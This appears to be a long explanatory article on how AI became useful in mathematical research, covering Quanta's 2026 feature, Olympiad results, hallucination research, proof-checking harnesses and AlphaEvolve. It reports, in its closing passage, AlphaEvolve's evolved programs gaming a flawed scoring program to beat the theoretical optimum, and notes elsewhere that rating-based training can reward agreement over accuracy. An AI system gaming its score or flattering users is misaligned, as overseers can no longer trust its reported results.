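# How AI became useful in mathematical research: Quanta Magazine's April 2026 report, its evidence and its forecasts

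## What Quanta reported in April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Mathematical research consists of finding statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects and proving that they are true. Computers have helped with this work for about 80 years. During 2025, a growing number of mathematicians also began to use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text and produce text, including program code and proofs. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes described the change in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a long feature published by Quanta Magazine on 13 April 2026.

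Quanta is an online magazine about mathematics and basic science. The Simons Foundation, which funds research in those fields, launched it in 2012. According to the magazine's own *About Quanta*, the staff alone decide what to cover, nobody outside the news team reviews an article before publication, and the magazine has no part in the foundation's grant-giving. Its money comes from the foundation, not from the AI companies that figure heavily in the April 2026 story.

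The reporting ran from the autumn of 2025 into the first months of 2026, and Kakaes began it skeptical about AI's impact on mathematics. In September 2026, in *Transformation*, a new weekly column on mathematics and AI, Kakaes admitted to having "expected that impact to be limited". After two and a half decades in journalism, Kakaes was used to hype from the technology industry, had found LLMs unreliable at first hand, and expected to write about a tool with a few niche uses. The interviews changed that view. The change is not evidence about mathematics itself, but it suggests that Kakaes did not set out to report a revolution.

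### The order of the argument

Kakaes begins in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result did not show that AI could do research, but it persuaded mathematicians to try models they had dismissed as too error-prone. Some found that they could do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. Kakaes then turns to First Proof, a February 2026 test made up of ten research questions. AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help.

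Four pieces of research make up the body of the feature:

- Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with two mathematicians at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on AlphaEvolve. In this system an LLM rewrites computer programs and a scoring program keeps the best ones. They tried it on 67 problems.
- Ernest Ryu, also of UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that a method for finding the lowest point of a function, which Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, really does settle on that point.
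- Five mathematicians gave AlphaEvolve a question about the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, and found in its output a structure that they had not asked about.
- Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues were studying how spheres fit inside certain abstract spaces. A system built on Gemini proved a simple case, and that proof gave them the idea for the general one.

After describing the successes, Kakaes turns to the problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame complain of a flood of worthless AI-written papers, and Kakaes presents computer-checked proof as the remedy mathematicians hope will work. Kakaes then discusses teaching, since AI can now do much of the homework that professors used to set. The article ends with forecasts that differ widely, although the line under the headline, as listed in Quanta Magazine's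 *What's up in Mathematics*, says mathematicians agree that this is "just the beginning".

Kakaes chose the four cases because they were successes, so they don't show how often AI helps. Tao warns in the feature of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Of the four, only the AlphaEvolve project comes with a count of failed attempts. The system improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, equalled it for 36, and fell short on eight. It therefore did at least as well as earlier work on 59 of the 67 problems, or 88%. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind these numbers, likewise reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

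The Quanta Podcast followed up on the article with an episode released on 26 May, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The magazine's editor in chief, Samir Patel, talked with Kakaes about how AI is changing both how mathematicians work and why they do mathematics at all.

### Who speaks, and for whom they work

Kakaes draws on sixteen named people. Ten of them work for an AI company or had worked with one on research the feature describes.

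| Tie to AI companies in the feature | People |
|---|---|
| Employed by one | Pushmeet Kohli (Google DeepMind's vice president of science); François Charton (Axiom, a start-up for AI in mathematics); Ken Ono (Axiom, on leave from the University of Virginia); Ernest Ryu (OpenAI, on leave from UCLA) |
| Did research with Google DeepMind | Terence Tao; Javier Gómez-Serrano; Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society; Jordan Ellenberg, Nicolás Libedinsky and Geordie Williamson, three of the five who studied shuffles |
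| None mentioned | Daniel Litt; Joel David Hamkins; Akshay Venkatesh (Institute for Advanced Study); Igor Pak (UCLA); Johannes Schmitt (Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich); Jeremy Avigad (Carnegie Mellon University) |

Ryu found his proof before he worked for OpenAI; he took the job a few months after sharing the paper. But all four research examples involve a company, and three relied on Google DeepMind's staff and on systems the public could not use. Kakaes acknowledges this and describes the typical case as expert mathematicians getting "help from a big tech company".

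Mathematicians' company ties do not predict their opinions of AI very well. Ono, who works for Axiom, is "deeply concerned" about what AI will do to training and jobs. Litt, for whom the feature mentions no company tie, has written that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer". The ties probably matter more for which results there were to report. A mathematician without a contact at DeepMind could not have run AlphaEvolve overnight on a hunch, as Ellenberg's group did.

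### The headline and the text

By the third paragraph, Kakaes has qualified the headline, writing that "no single new result is a world-beating breakthrough" and that some of the results match what professional journals publish. Ryu similarly judges his own proof good enough for a top journal in his field but not life-changing. In September Kakaes went further and wrote that at the time of the reporting "fundamental change had not yet arrived", though it was plainly coming. That is hard to reconcile with the headline's claim that the revolution "has arrived".

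The feature's claim of a revolution is consistent with its caveat about breakthroughs only if the revolution is in how mathematicians work, not in what they had proved. The feature has good support for a change in how they work. Gómez-Serrano estimates that he spends about two-thirds of his time using AI, and Litt holds that AI is changing how people do mathematics even when the problems it solves are easy. The caveat about breakthroughs was soon out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives 20 May, five weeks after the feature, as the date of OpenAI's answer to a famous question from 1946. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September the company announced a far larger result, about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

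### Proofs, conjectures and counterexamples

A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted statements to a new one. One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Any two even numbers have the form 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b). That is twice a whole number, so it is even. This argument covers every pair of even numbers, which testing pairs one by one could not do because there are infinitely many.

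A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes or proposes but nobody has yet proved. It can be false even when many examples support it. For n = 0, 1 and 2, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime numbers (divisible only by 1 and themselves). The formula gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so one might conjecture that it always does. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general statement is false. Counterexamples are often much easier to check than to find, so searching for them is a natural job for a computer.

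OpenAI's result of May 2026 was of this kind. It concerned how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more of these pairs than the conjecture allows. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a construction, meaning an explicit object with properties they can state and check.

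An open problem is a question to which nobody has published an answer. Some are conjectures that still need a proof or a counterexample, and others are questions about how large or small something can be. Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems have no answer key, so the only way to know whether an AI system's solution is right is to go through the argument.

### Why language models make confident errors

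An LLM is trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model so that it assigns high probability to the kind of text found in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they refine its answers, often to make it more accurate. A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the blog Inside Privacy, describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before choosing one.

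A false step in a proof can look just like a true one. One open problem that Pak mentions in the feature is whether π + e is irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Someone might argue that π and e are both irrational, that the sum of two irrational numbers is irrational, and that π + e is therefore irrational. This reads like a textbook, and π and e are indeed irrational, but the rule about sums is false because √2 and 2 − √2 are both irrational and their sum is 2. The conclusion may still be true, but this argument gives no reason to believe it.

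The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in this way, and pointed out that a model, unlike a human colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more technical explanation of these plausible falsehoods, usually called "hallucinations" when they come from an LLM. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. Its argument has a part for each stage of training.

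For pretraining, they compare producing true statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and reject it otherwise. A model that seldom produced errors would make a good judge. So wherever the training data do not allow good judgments, the model must produce errors. In symbols,

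error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judge's error rate is measured on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that sound plausible. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no rule connects a name with a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

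Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how the standard tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8, and leaving a blank would score higher. They propose changing the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on.

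It is less clear how much of this carries over to mathematics. Unlike birthdays, valid proof steps follow rules, so the lower bound on errors about birthdays does not apply to proofs, and a better model can make fewer errors in them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the explanation from Kalai and colleagues as one of three that complement each other. Another is a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The third is that people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy. However, there is also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. None of this work predicts how often a given model will fail on a given kind of proof.

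The types of failure are better documented. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) identifies four patterns in the errors that mathematicians found in AI answers to their own research questions. Two are invented citations and "premise smuggling", which means introducing an assumption into the argument without justifying it. The faulty proofs were long, well typeset and formally structured. The study's follow-up test covered only eight proofs on three questions, so it illustrates the patterns but doesn't measure how common they are.

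Schmitt, who uses LLMs as conversation partners, finds it strange that they make so many basic mistakes and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas. He told Kakaes that hardly anyone with mathematical training would do both. Some of his colleagues stopped listening because of the mistakes, which Schmitt puts up with for the sake of the ideas.

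## How AI models reached gold-level scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Many mathematicians had dismissed language models because of mistakes like these. According to the Quanta Magazine feature, the "tipping point" came with the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

The contest dates from 1959. Each country sends up to six competitors, all under 20 and not yet at university. They work on three problems a day for two days, and each problem is worth up to seven points, according to a summary of the rules by HSBC (2026), a sponsor of the 2026 contest. Each session lasts 4.5 hours, and a perfect score is 42 points. Contestants must write complete proofs, and a correct answer without a proof earns little.

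In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that their models had scored 35 at the Mathematical Olympiad. Both companies' models solved the first five problems completely and earned no points on the sixth, which was about tiling a grid. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that 35 was exactly the threshold for a gold medal that year. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and five of them had perfect scores.

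Only DeepMind had officially entered, and the contest's coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they used for the students. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools, and arranged its own grading. SpaceDaily (2025) reported that three former medalists independently graded each proof. DeepMind's score is therefore better supported, though both companies released their proofs publicly.

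Even the official grading covered only the answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that the organizers did not validate the process or the system that produced the proofs. Readers have to rely on each company's word that its model kept to the time limit and had no human help.

### From formal languages to ordinary prose

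In 2024, DeepMind had taken a very different approach, combining two specialized systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for algebra and number theory. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They then translated the proofs back. The computation took two to three days.

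The large advantage of the formal approach is that if Lean accepts a proof, the logic is right, and people only have to check that the translated statement matches the original problem. DeepMind gave up that guarantee in 2025 by switching to proofs in ordinary mathematical English. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems, wrote them from the official problem texts within the 4.5-hour limit. No proof checker verified the logic, so only the model or a human grader could catch an error. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said graders found the proofs clear, precise and mostly "easy to follow".

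Luong and Lockhart, who coordinated the project, outline its main techniques. The model used what they call parallel thinking, in which it explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. DeepMind also gave the model extra reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. The data for this training included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The model also had access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

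Luong and Lockhart do not say how much each ingredient contributed. The hints were tailored to the contest, so the result is a little less general than some coverage suggested. Axios, for example, described both companies' systems as general-purpose models of the kind they also train for language and coding.

OpenAI disclosed less. Its researcher Noam Brown, in a thread quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, said that the model was a reasoning LLM not built for the Olympiad. He credited new general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and while a program can check a numerical answer at once, a proof may run to several pages and take an expert hours to check. OpenAI also used more computing power while the model was answering, so that it could explore many lines of reasoning, according to Pakistan Today's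 *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

### Getting the same score from public models

Neither model was publicly available at the time, and *MathArena* (2025) found that publicly available models did much worse. The MathArena project tests models on newly released contest problems, which cannot yet be in their training data. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for human graders. Even so, Grok 4 scored 21.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and GPT-5, released shortly after the contest, 38.1%. These scores are equivalent to between 9 and 16 points out of 42, too few for a bronze medal.

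Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got five of the six problems out of each of these three models without retraining any of them. They wrote software that calls the same model again and again, with different instructions for each role:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigor ahead of reaching a final answer and tell it to present a partial result as partial.
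2. **Improve.** The model reviews and continues its own draft. This step matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) on reasoning per request. Proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand, and the first draft almost always uses up the allowance. A second request brings a fresh one.
3. **Criticize.** The model, now instructed to act as a strict grader, goes through the solution step by step and lists its faults. It must not repair them.
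4. **Review the criticism.** In this optional step, the model deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the solution in light of the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The software accepts a solution that passes the grader's check five times out of five. It rejects one that still has serious faults after many rounds.

The grader sorts faults into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument. One example in the grader's instructions is the inference from A > B and C > D to A − C > B − D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would give 2 > 3. After finding a critical error, the grader ignores every later step that depends on it but still checks any independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but that the solution does not fully justify. The grader assumes that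 the step holds and continues checking. A single pass therefore identifies which parts of the argument have failed and which only need more detail.

The software requires five checks because a single check can miss an error. Suppose the grader misses a certain error one time in five. If the checks are independent, all five will miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the same model does every check, so the checks are unlikely to be fully independent, and an error of a kind that the model never detects will pass all five. Requiring five passes also means rejecting more sound proofs. If the grader wrongly rejects a sound proof one time in ten, that proof will pass five checks in a row only 59% of the time. Both error rates are hypothetical. Huang and Yang did not measure their grader's accuracy, but from long use they judge that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes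 flags trivial gaps.

Huang and Yang conclude that the models already had most of the ability they needed and that the pipeline turned it into rigorous proofs. The comparison with MathArena's baseline is not quite fair, because they ran their procedure repeatedly and did not match the baseline's computing power. A separate test is more convincing. After they published their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on that year's International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The score rose from 57.7% for the model alone to 94.5%, which moved it from 92nd place to third when measured against the 434 human participants.

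Software of this kind is called a harness. A harness helps when a model is better at recognizing a bad proof than at avoiding one, because the software can discard or repair the bad attempts. It cannot help much if no attempt contains the necessary idea, and Huang and Yang had no more success with the sixth problem than the two companies did. Their results also mean that a score reflects both the model and its harness. Someone who typed an Olympiad problem into Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer of 2025 would have gotten much weaker results than the pipeline got with the same model.

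Before the end of 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek also released a model, Math-V2, that reached a gold-level score on that year's problems. The Independent's *China’s DeepSeek releases first AI capable of top score at maths Olympiad* called it the first open model to do so.

### Perfect scores in July 2026

A year after the first gold-level results, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Participating companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that the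 organizers graded its solutions.

Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from a branch of the model it later released, not from the released model itself. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the developers ran this branch inside an internal harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, in the same week, but in AFP's report only Xiaohongshu explicitly says that the organizers did the grading.

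The chipmaker Nvidia also entered officially, and its system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff of 29. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the 2026 paper on the entry, compares human and AI grading. The official human graders gave full credit on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Two AI-based graders had put the total at roughly 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where they had credited proofs that the human graders mostly rejected. The error was small, but it affected the hardest cases, where readers most need a reliable grade.

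That is a reason for some caution about scores from private tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one of the more careful tests. The company had the model write four solutions to each of the six problems. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance by a fixed rule, and gave each seven points. The human grades make the total of 42 out of 42 credible, although the contest's organizers were not involved.

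Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also reported perfect scores for four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. This was an informal test that Das described on LinkedIn, so it is weaker evidence than the official results or Anthropic's.

Anthropic used no harness or tools and allowed up to 256,000 tokens of output per attempt, nearly eight times the reasoning limit that Huang and Yang had to work around a year earlier. Within a single long answer, a model can now do much of what their pipeline managed externally, such as continuing a draft and checking it.

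The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) shows the same trend across several models. AutoFyn is a harness, and its developers ran five models on the 2026 problems both in AutoFyn and in each provider's own coding agent. They gave seven points for a complete proof and zero for anything less. GLM 5.2 gained the most, rising from 20.7 to 32.0 points, which would have put it past the gold cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both settings. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs with either harness. So a good harness can make up for much of a middling model's unreliability, but its help is limited, and the strongest models no longer need one for problems of this difficulty.

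### Whether summer 2025 was the tipping point

Kakaes claims that the Olympiad results led mathematicians to try models they had dismissed, and that the summer of 2025 marked an inflection point in what AI could do. The evidence for the first claim is better.

Kakaes writes that mathematicians were shocked and began experimenting. Ernest Ryu, who paid more attention to LLMs after the contest, is the only person named in the feature whose change of mind Kakaes ties directly to the Olympiad. Other interviewees describe a more gradual change. Johannes Schmitt says that LLMs became good conversation partners "over the course of 2025", and Terence Tao also speaks of the year as a whole.

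Some mathematicians found AI useful well before July. Tao and his colleagues started working with AlphaEvolve in January 2025, and by late May they had tried it on all 67 problems in their study. Daniel Litt, who has been testing language models on mathematics since 2020, says they became really useful in February 2025 with o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepMind has used AI to work on mathematical problems since 2018, and François Charton began in 2019, at first with problems whose solutions were already known. By 2024 Charton and a few others were using AI to build new objects, such as sets of grid points in which no three form an isosceles triangle.

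Of these earlier dates, Litt's is stronger evidence against Kakaes's account than AlphaEvolve's. It concerns a chatbot model of the kind that many mathematicians supposedly started using only after the Olympiad, while AlphaEvolve was closed to the public.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, makes a stronger case against an inflection point in capability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the five problems that the models solved had ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 Olympiad problems were therefore either already within reach or much too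 hard, and none was at a difficulty that might have revealed a new ability.

Problem 3, the hardest of the five that the models solved, concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). A natural first move is to set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides f(n)^f(n), so it must divide nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next yields most of the rest of the solution. The models' proofs follow this route, which human solvers also take.

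The models' proofs were less elegant on Problem 1, the easiest for people, which is about covering a triangular array of points with n lines. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so the problem reduces to n = 3. Chen makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models' proofs take paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the models' lack of spatial intuition.

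Epoch AI credits the models with one real achievement, their reliability. Each had a single submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. This matters more than the article's title suggests, because mathematicians had been ignoring LLMs mainly for their errors. Five sound proofs directly addressed that objection, even if the problems were not especially hard.

Still, these were contest problems, whose setters know that a teenager can solve them in a few hours. Open problems come with no such guarantee, since they may be false as stated or need methods that do not exist yet.

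Mathematicians who opened a chatbot the week after the Olympiad were using different systems from the experimental ones that scored 35 points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "many months" before the company released a model at that level, and DeepMind planned to give its version to trusted testers before subscribers. However, Thang Luong of DeepMind told Axios that the contest model was very close to the Gemini that people could already use.

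July 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for when many mathematicians began to take these models seriously. The models probably became useful in research about half a year earlier, at least for people like Litt and Tao who were already trying them.

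## Searching for mathematical objects with programs that evolve: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the system that Tao and his colleagues used, writes computer code to search for mathematical constructions, such as a tight packing of boxes or a large set of points with some special property. It doesn't write proofs. Its language model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a chatbot, but they do much less harm because a scoring program tests everything the model writes, and the system soon discards the failures.

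### The loop

A person starts by writing the scoring program, which takes a candidate object and gives it a number. The person also supplies a simple starting program and a prompt that describes the task, often with some advice. The rest runs automatically:

```
programs = [starting program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = some of the best programs so far
    child   = LLM(parents, scores, advice)   # a changed program
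    object  = run(child)                     # within a time limit
    score   = scoring_program(object)
    add child to programs; drop the weakest
return the best object found
```

Most random changes to a program break it, but an LLM can edit a program so that it still runs, build on an idea in one of the parent programs, or try something the user suggested. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem.

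On one of the simpler problems, the cheapest way to beat the best published result was to run a small LLM many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a harder problem, the small model never reached the best constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a few weaker ones, possibly because the weaker models' odd suggestions added variety.

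### Evolving the search instead of the object

Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no triangles and no closed loops of four lines. The usual computer method, local search, works on the network directly. It starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time and keeps the changes that help. This is fast, but it often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change can improve.

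AlphaEvolve can instead evolve programs that build the network. The best answer to this problem is a highly symmetrical network called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which a short program can describe. Most of the messy networks where local search gets stuck probably have no short description, so searching among programs favors orderly objects. But calling an LLM takes far longer than adding a line to the network, so this approach may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

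To get around this, Georgiev and his coauthors had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for the object, an approach they call search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it reaches. One slow LLM call can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, programs that explore widely tend to score best, and later ones that make fine adjustments take over. The winning object may therefore come from a chain of programs that is hard to interpret, but anyone can still check the object.

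To look for a general pattern, the researchers used what they call generalizer mode, in which the program has to build an object for any size n and its score is an average over many sizes. The prompt can include the best solutions found for small n, in the hope that the LLM will find a pattern and extend it. This is harder, but when it works it can give people a formula to study.

### Two forerunners

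François Charton also trained AI models on mathematics, in experiments that began in 2019, but not to write programs. In 2024 Charton, Jordan Ellenberg, Adam Wagner and Geordie Williamson introduced PatternBoost. It uses local search to produce a collection of good objects, then trains a model on the best of them to generate starting points for the next round of search. PatternBoost disproved a 30-year-old conjecture and placed 110 points on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle.

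The idea of evolving programs with an LLM comes from FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch found record-sized cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, in spaces where each coordinate has only three possible values. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of LLM samples, and larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples and benefits from stronger models. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Davis (2025) counted four mathematical problems on which FunSearch had succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve at its launch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, presents it as a general coding agent for scientific and mathematical problems.

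### Tiling a grid

The sixth problem of the 2025 Olympiad, which neither company's model solved, shows what AlphaEvolve can and can't do. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025×2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

One simple answer leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest with strips, n − 1 above the diagonal and n − 1 below it. On a 4×4 grid that takes six tiles, but five are enough. In this arrangement each letter is a tile and # is an uncovered square:

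```
A # B B
A C C #
# C C D
E E # D
```

When n is a perfect square, the smallest possible number is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 4 this gives 5, and for n = 2025 it gives 2,112, compared with 4,048 for the diagonal method.

Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and asked for a Python function that returns a tiling for any n. The score was the number of tiles plus a penalty, so lower was better. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. Otherwise, each row and column added to the penalty the difference between its number of uncovered squares and one. If tile A is removed from the picture above, for example, the top two rows have two uncovered squares each and the first column has three, so the penalty is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. With the four remaining tiles, the score is 8, which is worse than the complete tiling's 5 but better than the score of a tiling with many more errors. Such differences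 let the programs improve step by step.

The researchers showed the LLM tilings from earlier programs for several small n and encouraged it to extend the pattern. They scored the programs only on perfect squares, where AlphaEvolve found the optimal tilings. One of these successful programs gave inconsistent results on other grid sizes, which did not affect the score. It was not clear why some of the successful programs worked.

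AlphaEvolve solved only the easier half of the Olympiad problem. A tiling with five tiles proves that five are enough, but proving that four are too few takes an argument about every possible tiling. Part of that argument is easy to see in the picture from five squares, the four corners and the top left square of tile C. Any rectangle that contains two of these squares also contains an uncovered one, so no two of them can share a tile. At least five tiles are therefore necessary when the uncovered squares are in these positions.

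A computer could check all 23 other ways to place the uncovered squares on a 4×4 grid. On the full grid, the number of placements has more than 5,800 digits, so only a general argument can cover them all. If AlphaEvolve ran for a month without finding a tiling with 2,111 tiles, there might be no such tiling, or the search might have missed it.

Other AI systems can sometimes prove facts about what AlphaEvolve finds. One of the 67 problems is about a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. The task is to find a small Kakeya set, which is a set that contains a whole line in every direction. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. Gemini Deep Think proved formulas for the sizes of such sets, though the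 proofs don't rule out smaller ones. In one case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and his coauthors give no overall tally in the text of their paper, but their accounts of the individual problems fit Quanta Magazine's counts of 23 improvements, 36 matches and eight shortfalls quite well. They describe 20 clear improvements, about four borderline ones and roughly eight clear shortfalls.

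One borderline case concerns N!, the product of all the whole numbers up to N. The task is to write it as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve beat a benchmark program for 20 of the values of N tested. An exact method later showed that many of AlphaEvolve's answers were still a little below the best possible.

Several of the 36 matches were on problems whose answers were already known, so AlphaEvolve could not have done better. On other problems, the researchers hoped to disprove famous conjectures, but the search found only examples that people already knew. That is weak evidence that the conjectures are true, since counterexamples may be hard to find. The 59 improvements and matches therefore do not amount to an 88% success rate in research.

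The improvements were mostly small. AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the smallest cubic box known to hold 11 cubes of side 1 from about 2.912 to 2.895. Another problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions, the answer is easy to find with coins, six of which fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. The true maximum is unknown, and the best proven upper limit is 868.

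AlphaEvolve also improved on PatternBoost's 110 points without an isosceles triangle. The PatternBoost team had suspected that 112 were possible but had not found them despite searching for many months. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, after the researchers told it that the best arrangements were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edges of the grid.

Not all the records lasted. One problem asks how many distinct differences two sets of whole numbers can produce while producing few distinct sums. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound on the relevant exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the older ones.

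Some of the more interesting results came from experiments that set no records. In one, the researchers thought they knew exactly which values made an inequality about polynomials true, and they used AlphaEvolve to check. The search suggested that the range was slightly larger. They had overlooked a consequence of their assumption that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They corrected the mistake and proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

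Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have matched any one of the results with a few months' work. The team took a day or two for each, often in fields where they weren't experts. Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea. The modest size of the improvements and the lack of any counterexample to a major conjecture support this view.

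### Where the method breaks down

The search will exploit any gap between the score and what the researchers want. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for each possible share of connecting lines. It proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart. The scoring program joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can run below the curve. The evolved programs spaced their points to cut off as much area as possible and scored better than the theoretical optimum.

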